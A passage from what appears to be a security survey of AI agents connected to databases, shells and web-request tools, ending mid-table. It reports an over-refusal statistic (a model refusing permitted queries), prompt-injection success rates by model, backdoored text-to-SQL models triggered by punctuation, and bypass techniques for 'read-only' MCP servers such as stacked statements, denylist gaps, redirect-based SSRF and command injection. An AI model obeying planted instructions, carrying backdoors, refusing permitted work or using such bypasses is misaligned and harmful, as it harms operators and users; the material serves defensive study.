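A second experiment used newer models and got higher rates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, planted SQL in database fields, and in separate tests planted Python code or shell commands. They ran four models inside the same open-source agent, DB-GPT:

| Model | Planted SQL succeeded | Planted code or shell commands succeeded |
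|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 68% |

The rates are higher partly because Wang and colleagues used a lower threshold for success. They counted any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single response, and DB-GPT's sandbox kept the planted code away from the host machine. Each percentage is also based on only 25 attacks, so the gap between 24% and 48% is six attacks, too few to rank the models on. But GPT-5.2 let through 12 of 25 attacks with planted SQL, even though it was one of the two models that never fetched a private address in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's tests.

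In May 2026 the researchers also tested two commercial services. The Databricks agent blocked all the planted SQL and code. Google's BigQuery agent, which runs only SQL, let through 24% of the planted SQL. Wang and colleagues attribute Databricks' result to strong policy instructions that persist through a session, since the agent often cited a policy when it refused. That is plausible, but they couldn't see inside the service, and its data catalogue also restricted what the agent could reach, so the test doesn't show how much the instructions and the catalogue each contributed.

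When a planted document gave a false rule for calculating a figure, Databricks reported a figure close to the attacker's in 80% of tests and BigQuery in 84%. As with the fake job posting, the agent runs no forbidden query, so limits on the SQL don't prevent the attack.

### Rules in the prompt when nobody is attacking

Current models follow rules in a prompt better than GPT-3.5 did, but not reliably, even when everyone is honest. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, a user's role, and a list of the tables, columns and operations open to that role, without trying to trick them. The models were supposed to refuse any question that required access beyond that list.

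The table shows the share of all questions for which a model wrote a query that broke the rules. The three question sets are ordered from easiest to hardest.

| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Snowflake's 7B text-to-SQL model | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Share of cases where the model should refuse | 47% | 65% | 76% |

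The last row, for the full dataset, shows roughly how a model would score if it ignored the rules altogether. The Snowflake model, a small model specialised in writing SQL, did about as badly. Reasoning seems to help a lot. DeepSeek V3.2 broke the rules on 2.1% of the Spider questions in its reasoning version and on 33.6% in its coding version. But Fei and colleagues also found cases where a model applied the rules correctly while reasoning and then wrote a forbidden query anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too cautious, refusing a permitted request in 8.6% of the LiveSQLBench cases.

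A database that enforces the same permissions would reject the forbidden queries, and Fei and colleagues don't propose replacing those checks with a model. But if the queries came through an account like the one on the job-market site, the database would run them.

Adding rules to the prompt may even make some attacks more successful. On the ticket site, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian put a list of permitted addresses in the prompt, which stopped every direct attack. They then planted a review that claimed the list had changed. GPT-oss had followed the earlier planted review in five of ten attempts, but it never followed the new one. Llama 3.3 went from six in ten to ten in ten. Because the review had changed along with the prompt, the rules may not have caused Llama's increase, but they didn't protect it from the attack.

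### Models with a built-in weakness

The attacks described so far assume that nobody has tampered with the model itself. A developer who downloads a ready-made text-to-SQL model from a public platform can't be sure of that. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker adds some poisoned examples to the training data, trains the model and uploads it. An inconspicuous trigger in a question, such as an extra punctuation mark, then makes the model write harmful SQL.

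Poisoning 0.44% of the data produced a success rate of 79.41%, and the highest rate across 60 poisoned models was 85.81%. An earlier study, *TrojanSQL*, reported rates of up to 99% for models with extra training and 89% for models that relied on prompting. Comparing these rates with those for planted records makes little sense, because here the attacker has built the weakness in. The results do matter for choosing a model. The poisoned models still did well on ordinary questions, so a good accuracy score is no evidence that a model is safe to connect to a database.

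### Whether better models solve the problem

There is decent evidence that this weakness could be temporary. Simple prompts that worked on most of the 2023 models now fail against the best ones. Developers also report steady progress in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It also found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to prompt injection than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that Wang and colleagues attacked. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, attacks that adapt to the model succeeded against it 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

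None of these figures comes from a SQL tool, which matters because the setting strongly affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that 78.6% to 57.1%.

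Repetition is the other difficulty. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If p is 1 in 500, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 500 attempts. Naik and colleagues point out that a company of 100 people could then leak its data within five days, assuming each person asks one question a day that brings up the planted record. That assumption is too pessimistic for many records. The formula also overstates the effect of repeated attempts. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the system card reports 78.6%, so some scenarios probably resist any number of attempts. Still, a planted record stays in place without further effort from the attacker, and every employee whose question brings it up triggers another attempt.

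In their later article, Pedro and colleagues call GPT-4's resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation", because it depended on the model's behaviour and didn't stop a determined attacker. Part of that judgement is now out of date. Developers train models to resist these attacks and measure how well they do, so resistance is no longer incidental, and the newer figures show that it can hold through thousands of attempts. A strong model may well be enough protection for a tool that reads a public product catalogue.

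"Dependable" is harder to defend, because the experiments suggest that a model's good score elsewhere is a poor guide to how it will behave with a developer's own tools and data. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each had a perfect record in one setting and failed in another. The strongest model in a system also may not be the one that reads the records. When Naik and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in charge and left the SQL to GPT-4.1 mini, the numbers leaked once in every 6 to 16 attempts. The smaller model paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the larger one received no direct sign of an attack.

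Even Fable 5 followed a planted instruction in a test described by the security vendor Reco. The model had been told to treat the contents of records as data and never to obey them, but after reading a customer note that contained the instruction, it looked up another company's sales deal, which the user hadn't asked for. A single case from a vendor doesn't show how often this happens. The tool in that test could only search for sales opportunities, so the mistake led only to an unwanted search. The chatbot on the job-market site had an account that could delete the whole database, so its developer would need the model to be right every time.

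## Audits of database tools advertised as read-only

The chatbot on the job-market site could delete tables because its database account had permission to. Developers who connect an agent to a real database often want it only to answer questions, so they choose a tool with a read-only mode. The model still writes the whole SQL statement, but the handler is meant to ensure that the statement only reads data.

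Since 2025, security researchers have tested many of these read-only modes and bypassed most of the ones they describe. The flaws are mostly ordinary programming mistakes, but some developers needed several attempts to fix them.

### Anthropic's Postgres server

Anthropic released a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL in November 2024, when it introduced the protocol. An agent could use the server to list tables, inspect their structure and run queries that were meant to be read-only. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw that let a query write to the database.

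The server relied on a feature of PostgreSQL. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and a program can declare it read-only when opening it. PostgreSQL then refuses every write until the transaction closes, either with COMMIT, which keeps its changes, or with ROLLBACK, which discards them. For each tool call, the handler went through four steps:

1. It took an open connection from a pool, a set of connections that successive calls share.
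2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the model's string to the database.
4. It rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

PostgreSQL refused the string if it was a single statement that deleted every table. But the function that sent the string also accepted several statements separated by semicolons. The string could begin by closing the transaction, and any statements after that ran outside it with the account's full permissions. The handler's own ROLLBACK could not undo them because the transaction had already ended.

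Datadog Security Labs call this SQL injection. The tool is supposed to run whatever SQL it receives, but the developer had written a fixed sequence of commands with room for one query in the middle, and the input could change that sequence. The server was designed to give the model broad read access, but it also allowed writes by mistake.

Datadog Security Labs recommend connecting through an account with few permissions in any case. An account without permission to delete tables can't delete them even outside a transaction. But a restricted account did not remove the whole problem, because different calls shared the same connections. Each PostgreSQL connection has its own settings, such as how long a statement may run before the database cancels it, and even a restricted account can change many of them. PostgreSQL undoes such a change if the surrounding transaction rolls back, but here the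 input had already closed the transaction, so the new setting stayed on the connection for the next call, which might come from another user.

In Datadog's demonstration, one call set the time limit to one millisecond, and any later query on that connection failed if it took longer. The pool discarded a connection only after it had been idle for ten seconds, so the fault could last much longer on a busy server.

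With the patch, the handler sends the model's string as a prepared statement, the mechanism behind parameterised queries. The model still writes the whole string, with no placeholders, but PostgreSQL accepts only one statement in this form, so an attacker can't close the transaction and then add a second command. The handler also destroys the connection after each call, so no settings carry over. This makes calls somewhat slower, since each one has to open a new connection.

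The repair took a while to arrive, and it didn't reach everyone:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the first version, which contains the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for such reports |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the first report, sends another with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries, a software company, receives the patch and releases a repaired version of its own copy the same day |
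| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic repairs its source code and archives the server, along with others it considers unready for production |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic's deprecation of the server takes effect |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog Security Labs publish their account |

Anthropic fixed the source code but did not release a new package, so anyone who installed the server by name still got the flawed version. When Datadog Security Labs published, the deprecated package still had 21,000 downloads a week on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and about 1,000 more on Docker Hub. These figures don't measure the number of exposed databases, because automated builds often download the same package repeatedly, and some users will have connected it to test data or through a restricted account.

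### A repair that took three attempts

pgAdmin 4, a program for administering PostgreSQL databases, has an AI assistant with a tool that runs SQL written by the model. The assistant relied on the same kind of read-only transaction and had the same flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The entry appeared in June 2026, ten months after Datadog's article.

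The entry describes an indirect prompt injection planted in a row or comment that the assistant may read. The resulting query runs with the pgAdmin user's permissions, and database administrators often have broad permissions. If the user is a superuser, the attack could extend to running programs on the database server.

The first fix, in version 9.16, used the open-source parser sqlparse to check each query before it ran. A query passed only if sqlparse found exactly one statement in the string and that statement began with one of six permitted words, such as SELECT or SHOW. Six weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) reported that the check could be bypassed. sqlparse and PostgreSQL follow different rules about where quoted text ends, so sqlparse could parse a string as one SELECT when PostgreSQL would parse it as several statements.

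For the second attempt, a developer proposed sending the string as a prepared statement so that PostgreSQL would divide it itself. This approach was sound, and Datadog's patch used it. But the library that connects pgAdmin to the database ignores a request for a prepared statement when a certain connection setting is blank, which is pgAdmin's default. The library gave no error, so the proposed code looked correct but did not protect anyone using the default configuration.

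The third version sets that value directly on the assistant's connection. In a test on PostgreSQL 18, the database ran the attack string under the old setting and rejected it under the new one. Version 9.17 includes this fix.

Ordinary queries work with or without the fault, so a developer who tested the second version only with those would not have noticed it. Finding it required sending the attack to a real database with pgAdmin's default settings.

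### Why checks on the text fail

Other servers try to recognise harmful queries from their text before running them. Such a check is sound if every query it accepts is one that changes nothing:

```
{ q : the check accepts q }  ⊆  { q : effect(q, c) changes nothing }
```

As before, q is the query and c is the handler's credentials. The symbol means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. The developer's check determines the left set. The right set depends on the database's grammar, every function in the database and the account's permissions. The developer has to anticipate all of these, because an attacker needs only one query that the check wrongly accepts.

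Many checks use a denylist, which forbids certain words or operations and allows everything else. The security bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (AWS, 2026) reports that the denylist in AWS's open-source Postgres MCP server was incomplete, so planted SQL could change data in read-only mode. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, an article on the fix, explains some of the gaps. The list included SET, the command that changes a session's settings, but the check matched only whole words, so it missed a PostgreSQL function with a longer name that does the same thing. Quotation marks around a name could also hide it from the check.

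AWS fixed the problem by lengthening the list and improving how it handles quotation marks. The changes close the known gaps, but like Hardy's list of protected files, the list will need more entries.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments inside a SQL statement could prevent the check in AWS's MySQL server from recognising that it should block the statement.

ProxySQL is a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases. According to Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774*, its tool `run_sql_readonly` rejected strings that contained phrases on a denylist and accepted the rest if they began with a word such as SELECT. However, the database connection allowed several statements in one string. Sawicki sent a harmless query followed by a statement that renamed a table, an operation missing from the denylist. The database renamed the table, and ProxySQL returned only the result of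 the first query. The only symptom was an error on the next call, because the handler had left some results unread on the shared connection.

Sawicki reproduced this flaw in three official releases, and version 4.0.9 fixes it. An attacker needed access to ProxySQL's MCP address, which required no login if the operator had left the authentication setting empty. The configured account also needed permission to make the change.

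Limiting the string to one statement would have stopped that attack, but a single SELECT can still do harm. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) concerns a database server from ExecuteAutomation that checked only whether the query began with "select". A SELECT can call a function that updates a table or disconnects another user. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used a SELECT to stop somebody else's long-running query.

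The text of a query doesn't show what its functions do, because their definitions are in the database. The same SELECT could be harmless in one company's database and destructive in another's. A read-only transaction would stop a function from writing to a table, since PostgreSQL applies the restriction to whatever the function does, but it wouldn't stop the function from disconnecting a user, because that isn't a write.

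Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, had stricter checks than any of these. In its restricted mode, it parsed each query, checked the functions against an allowlist of permitted ones, and then ran the query in a read-only transaction. But VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the server did not apply the allowlist everywhere a query can call a function, so a query could read files on the database server. The read-only transaction did not prevent this because reading a file does not change any data.

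This flaw affects only operators whose database account is allowed to read the server's files, which ordinary accounts are not. But those files can hold passwords or encryption keys, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, rates the severity at 9.2 out of 10. The flaw also shows that read-only access doesn't protect confidential data, because a query can satisfy the rule in the formula and still copy out everything the account can read.

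George Chen reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, according to Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (2026). In early September the fix was still awaiting review. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), a page that tracks the flaw, listed no fixed version as of 2 December. Until one is released, operators have to rely on an account that can't read the server's files.

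### How many servers have such flaws

Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester, reported at the German OWASP Day in September 2026 that he had found flaws in 18 of 19 SQL MCP servers advertised as read-only, each within 30 minutes. His talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)* (Hildebrand, 2026), gives a better idea of how common these flaws are than individual advisories do, because researchers seldom publish an advisory about a server that passed. As an example of the danger, the abstract mentions a customer-service chatbot that an attacker could use to change product prices or users' passwords.

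If the 19 servers were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the share of flawed servers between 74% and nearly 100%. But Hildebrand doesn't say in the abstract how they were chosen or how serious a fault had to be to count. Some of the 18 may have let an attacker only change settings, and others may have let an attacker take over the server. The 30-minute figure may be more useful because it suggests that finding such a flaw takes little time, although it comes from a specialist who knew what to look for.

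*MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) gives a lower count, attributing to Hildebrand a series of posts from July 2026 that found flaws in 14 servers. Both 14 and 18 are counts of servers with flaws, and they don't conflict, since Hildebrand may have tested more servers over the summer or held back some results until the developers had released fixes. Neither account establishes which explanation is correct.

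Vivek groups the causes into three kinds:

- Some servers had an incomplete denylist. One gap let a query change a database user's password.
- Some validated the query too weakly, for example by allowing several statements in one string.
- Some pasted a tool's arguments directly into a SQL statement.

The official server for the MariaDB database was among those affected, and at least one attack on PostgreSQL ran code on the database's machine. Vivek's account warrants some caution because he founded Draxlr, which sells a hosted alternative to such servers, and he dates Datadog's article to April 2026, eight months after it was published. But the first two causes he gives match the advisories from AWS, ProxySQL and ExecuteAutomation, which cover flaws that other researchers reported.

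The third cause is ordinary SQL injection, which can also affect a tool that looks narrow, much as a pasted file name let shell commands run through `save_report`.

Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found a flaw in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. The server verified each user's login token, assigned the user a clearance level and passed every query through a validator. But the tool's handler first added a database name, taken from a separate unvalidated parameter, to the front of the query, and the validator checked only the first part of the combined text. Anyone who controlled that parameter could run arbitrary commands on the database. Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the flaw. A fixed list of permitted database names, as OWASP recommends for table names, would have prevented the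 problem.

Akamai found this flaw while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool, and its article describes flaws in three of them. Three in 300 and Hildebrand's 18 in 19 measure different things, because Hildebrand tested only SQL servers advertised as read-only, whereas Akamai reviewed official servers in general, many of which probably never run SQL. Akamai also calls its three cases "representative samples of a broader problem", so three in 300 is not an estimate of how many servers have flaws.

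The other two cases involve missing logins as much as SQL. StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted queries from anyone who could reach it over the network and checked only that they began with SELECT. Akamai reports a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, for this flaw. StarTree added an optional login two weeks after Akamai first contacted it, but Akamai says the weakness in the query check remains.

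Alibaba's server for its RDS database service had a tool that searched descriptions of the database's tables. The tool was read-only and accepted no SQL, but it required no login, so anyone who could reach the server could learn the names and structure of the tables. Alibaba classed the report as "not applicable" and did not change the code. This information is less sensitive than the data in the tables, but it would help an attacker who later found a way to run queries.

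### Permissions as the real boundary

The most serious of AWS's bulletins that month, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), concerns SQL that could run system commands on the database's machine. It used PostgreSQL's ability to exchange data with other programs, which the check in AWS's Postgres server failed to block even in its default read-only mode. The attacker needed no login, only a way to plant text that an authorised user's agent would process. But the attack worked only under these conditions:

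- The customer ran PostgreSQL on a machine of their own, and not through a managed service.
- The MCP server connected to the database directly, using PostgreSQL's own network protocol.
- The database account was a superuser or had the specific role that allows it to start programs.
- The MCP server was older than version 1.1.7.

A customer could have removed the third condition without waiting for an update, and the database would then have refused the command regardless of the check's result. AWS therefore calls a dedicated account with minimal permissions "the strongest control". Its MySQL bulletin describes read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

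For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends an account that can connect and run SELECT on the parts of the database the agent needs. It also suggests making transactions read-only by default for that account. A PostgreSQL session can change that default, so the protection against the attack comes from the account's lack of write permission.

AWS's position is convenient for a vendor, since it makes the customer responsible when the software fails to be read-only as advertised. Sawicki agrees that the account's permissions limit the damage from the ProxySQL flaw, but he argues that this doesn't excuse it, because callers were authorised to use a read-only tool, not to write. Both positions seem right to me within their limits, but AWS and Sawicki are answering different questions.

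Sawicki addresses who should repair the software, while AWS addresses what an operator can rely on until it is repaired, so an operator connecting an agent now should follow AWS.

The formula leads to the same answer. A developer who improves the check is trying to shrink the left set, the statements the check accepts, until it fits inside the right set, the statements that change nothing. Using credentials with fewer permissions enlarges the right set instead, because a statement the database refuses has no effect, even if the developer never thought of it.

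Permissions have limits too. Datadog's shared time limit example worked through a restricted account, and flaws in the database itself can also undermine permissions. In *MySQL ошиблась всего на один байт. Его превратили в полноценный RCE*, Antipov (2026) reported in November that researchers at depthfirst had found dangerous flaws in Oracle, PostgreSQL and MySQL. An account with almost no rights could be enough to take over the server. Exploiting such a flaw generally requires sending particular SQL, which `run_query` would pass on, whereas `count_late_orders` has no parameter that could carry it. An operator who relies on permissions therefore also has to keep the database up to date.

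### Whether anyone exploits these flaws

None of these audits and advisories documents an attack on a real company. HOL says its article on AWS's denylist does not claim active exploitation. As of 2 December 2026, three months after publication, OffSeq had recorded no evidence of exploitation of the Postgres MCP Pro flaw and gave a 0.3% chance that attackers would use it within 30 days. This is consistent with the flaw's severity score of 9.2, which rates how bad an attack would be and how easy it would be to carry out, not how likely anyone is to try.

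The audits also tend to test only whether a tool will run a harmful query. Sawicki, for example, sent his SQL straight to the tool. In a prompt injection attack, a model would first have to write the query, and it may not. But if strangers can reach the server, they can exploit the flaws in ProxySQL and Pinot without a model, so operators can't rely on a model refusing to write the query.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. OffSeq itself warns that "a missing step is not evidence of safety", and part of its evidence comes from sensors that record attack traffic. Those sensors would be unlikely to detect an instruction in a customer's delivery note, because it reaches the database through the company's own agent and an authorised account. The reply may also look normal, as it did in ProxySQL. The clearest trace would be in a log of every statement the database received,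 but PostgreSQL doesn't keep one unless an administrator turns it on.

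## Scans and advisories for shell and web-request tools

Most audits of read-only database tools were manual attacks on a single product. GitHub holds tens of thousands of MCP servers, too many to attack by hand, so researchers looking for flaws in shell and web-request tools rely more on automated scans. Many of these scans use taint analysis, which traces untrusted data through a program's code to see where it ends up.

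Here is roughly what the flawed `save_report` tool looks like to such a scanner:

```
def save_report(args):
    name = args["name"]                       # source: the model wrote this
    path = "/reports/" + name                 # still tainted, as it contains name
    shell("tee " + path, input=args["text"])  # sink: a shell interprets path
```

The analysis marks the tool's argument (the source) as tainted, along with every value built from it. The scanner raises an alert if tainted text reaches a sink, a function where hostile text can do damage. It raises no alert if the text first passes through a sanitiser, such as a function that escapes special characters. Somebody has to list the sources, sinks and sanitisers in advance. The scan will miss a sink that isn't on the list, and may raise a false alarm when a developer has written an unusual check that works.

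An alert shows only that a route through the code exists, not that a model would ever write a harmful value or that the value would arrive intact.

### Early scans

LLMSmith, an early scanner, traced user input through the model's answer to functions that execute code. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives its first results: 13 flaws in six frameworks, 12 of which let an attacker run code on the server. The researchers also tested 51 finished applications and found flaws in 17, all but one of them allowing code execution. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that the final version of the work listed 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the flaws had CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of known flaws. Later researchers have turned to repairs, and the benchmark in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026)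 uses 116 flaws to test how well language models can fix them.

With MCP, similar mistakes could appear in thousands of small servers as well as in a few frameworks. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mistakes to developers who skip validation for the sake of flexibility or speed and paste the model's arguments straight into shell commands, program code or SQL. The paper surveys threats and defences and presents AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, but it doesn't count how many servers contain these mistakes.

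### VIPER-MCP: flaws that an agent can trigger

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues used VIPER-MCP to look for three kinds of flaw in GitHub repositories: command injection, SSRF, and path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the tool's intended folder. They collected 47,647 repositories and removed clients, documentation, copies and servers in less common languages, leaving 39,884.

The static pass is a taint analysis with a list of 367 sinks. Its alerts identify locations in files, but an agent calls tools by name, so attacking the server through an agent also requires knowing which tool to call. More queries then find the handler that contains each flow and the corresponding tool.

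The researchers then run the server, monitor its dangerous functions, and connect an agent to it. One model writes four differently worded prompts for each suspected flaw. After each round, another model scores whether the agent called the right tool and how far the attacker's value got, and the system uses the scores to revise the prompts. Agents often rewrote suspicious values into harmless ones, but in some cases the original value got through after enough revisions. The researchers count a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the value reached the dangerous function, and they could observe an effect.

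By this standard, Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when they wrote. In bytebot, the file-writing tool's handler put the unescaped file path into a shell command that ran with administrator privileges. An attacker who controlled the path could therefore run any command as administrator, though only inside bytebot's container.

A tool in lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages, takes a web address as a string and extracts a project number from it. The developer expected digits but never checked for them, and the handler inserted the extracted text into a file path. If the tool had taken the project number as an integer, no text could have reached the path.

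Sun and colleagues consider passing command arguments separately the strongest of the repairs they saw in these repositories. An allowlist works only if it is complete, and a path check works only if the handler checks the path after every transformation.

The VIPER-MCP paper also compares VIPER-MCP with two earlier scanners. MCPSafetyScanner uses agents to probe a running server, while the tested version of the Cisco scanner assesses a server mainly from its tool descriptions and settings.

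| Scanner | False alarms on 130 sound servers | Misses on 130 flawed servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

The test favours VIPER-MCP, because VIPER-MCP had originally found the flaws in 67 of the 130 flawed servers. Its ten misses must therefore all be among the other 63, where the miss rate is 16%. That is still a good result, but it's twice the published figure. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection.

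The researchers also tested the agent with five different models. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the prompts, they triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on the agent's model. This spread is much smaller than in the ticket-site experiment, where some models always fetched the private address and others never did. The result suggests that models differ less in resistance when an attacker can keep revising a prompt based on what the agent did. It may not extend to the strongest models of 2026, since none of them was tested.

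### ToFu: 253 flaws in 118 servers

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much higher rate. They called the tools directly, without an agent, on the principle that a handler should withstand any argument its schema allows.

The method is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. A string that holds a file path needs different tests from one that holds a web address, so a language model selects suitable checks from a list of 74 based on each tool's description. The fuzzer then calls the tool with hostile values of the right type, normally for 60 seconds. For servers written in Python, it also records which files, programs and network addresses the tool touches.

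This produced 508 possible flaws. Ananto and colleagues reviewed them by hand, dismissed 103 and merged 152 duplicates. The other 253 affected 343 tools in 118 of the 273 servers they tested:

| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| The tool returns hostile text without escaping it | 115 |
| A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Hostile text can forge entries in a log | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
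| The tool leaks data | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| The tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

Only ten of the 253 flaws involve a shell or a web request. More than two thirds concern unescaped text in outputs or logs. Unescaped text can matter, for example if a web page displays the output, but it doesn't give an attacker a shell.

The share of flawed tools is 10% of all 3,405 tools on the 273 servers, but nearer 23% of the roughly 1,500 that a full run of the fuzzer reached. Many tools were out of its reach because they need an account or an outside service.

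The SSRF count is probably too low. The network connection recorder doesn't work on JavaScript servers, and a later run with every check switched on found five more SSRF flaws in a single WordPress server.

### A shell tool that checked how the command began

Snyk, a security company, found a command injection flaw, CVE-2025-5277, in aws-mcp-server. The server lets an agent manage an Amazon cloud account through `aws`, Amazon's command-line program. It is a community project by the developer alexei-led, separate from Amazon's own database servers.

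The tool took a whole command as one string. It was meant to run `aws` and little else, so the handler checked that the string began with that word and didn't directly call certain critical services. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) reports that the handler did not check whether a second command followed, and that the server ran both. The ExecuteAutomation database server had much the same flaw, because it checked only that a query began with "select".

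Most users run such a server on their own computer, where strangers can't connect to it. Snyk's researchers reached one indirectly by planting an instruction in a source file, which they opened in the code editor Cursor. When the user later asked for a list of storage folders, the model wrote the proper command and added the attacker's to it. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the addition was easy to overlook.

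Snyk rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025. The maintainer partly fixed it two days later and completed the fix after Snyk pointed out the code that was still vulnerable. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected. According to the security company SentinelOne, the fix added validation for single commands and for pipes, which pass one program's output to the next.

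The handler still relied on recognising bad strings, and the new checks did not rule out command injection. In September 2025 two researchers at Trend reported another command injection flaw, in how the server handled its list of allowed commands. The maintainer rejected the report in December, and the flaw had no fix when Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made it public in April 2026. According to a matching entry, GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026), an attacker needs no login.

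The project's security document now describes a different design. In *AWS Model Context Protocol Server*, alexei-led writes, "The MCP server does not filter AWS commands". The main protection is the permissions on the user's Amazon account, and the program also runs inside a sandbox and a container. This may be why the maintainer rejected the later report, although Zero Day Initiative gives no reason. The design is less misleading than a filter that can be bypassed, since users know that the tool will run whatever `aws` command the model writes, but they have to work out for themselves what their permissions allow.

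### How a web address leads inside

When a handler passes a web address to a web client, the client looks up the host name's IP address and connects to it from the handler's machine. That IP address determines whether the request goes to the public internet or to the company's own network. If the handler checks only the text of the web address, or checks nothing, whoever influenced the model can choose which network the request reaches.

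Five organisations have fixed this flaw in their MCP servers after an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported it. They are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*).

Google's case is the most instructive because its tool looked fairly narrow. In MCP Toolbox for Databases, the model could supply a path (the part of a web address after the host name), and the handler cleaned its parameters. But NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that the web client followed redirects and did not check the IP address it was about to contact. A path that made the original host redirect the request could send it to an internal machine. A developer who builds the address in the handler, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian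 advise, also has to control redirects. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Its fix lets operators allow or block ranges of IP addresses and guards against host names whose IP address changes after the check.

A JPMorgan server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation seems to have introduced the flaw. Weaviate's Google module let the caller set the address of the service to contact, and the company fixed this by restricting the setting to Google's own hosts.

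Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. Finding it at five unrelated organisations is decent evidence that the mistake is easy to make, but little evidence of how common it is, because Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers Mohiuddin examined. Stanciuc also says that five servers run by US federal agencies still have open findings.

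*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It recommends that the handler check the IP address at the time of connection, because a host name can point to a public address when the handler checks it and to a private one a moment later. The handler should refuse private and local addresses, including any reached through a redirect. The draft also recommends that the operating system or container limit outgoing connections, in case the handler's check fails.

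Snyk found the same flaw in markdownify-mcp, a server that converts web pages and files to plain text. One of its functions fetched any address without checking it. Snyk reported this on 6 May 2025 and supplied a fix the next day, which the maintainer accepted.

### Why the figures differ so much

VIPER-MCP's total works out at one confirmed flaw per 376 repositories. Hildebrand, by contrast, found flaws in 18 of the 19 read-only SQL servers he reported on. The security company BlueRock found a possible SSRF flaw in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers, according to CloudTweaks (2026). These figures measure different things:

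| Study | Sample | What counted | Proof required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 repositories on GitHub | new, unintended flaws of three kinds | an agent caused a visible effect | 106 flaws |
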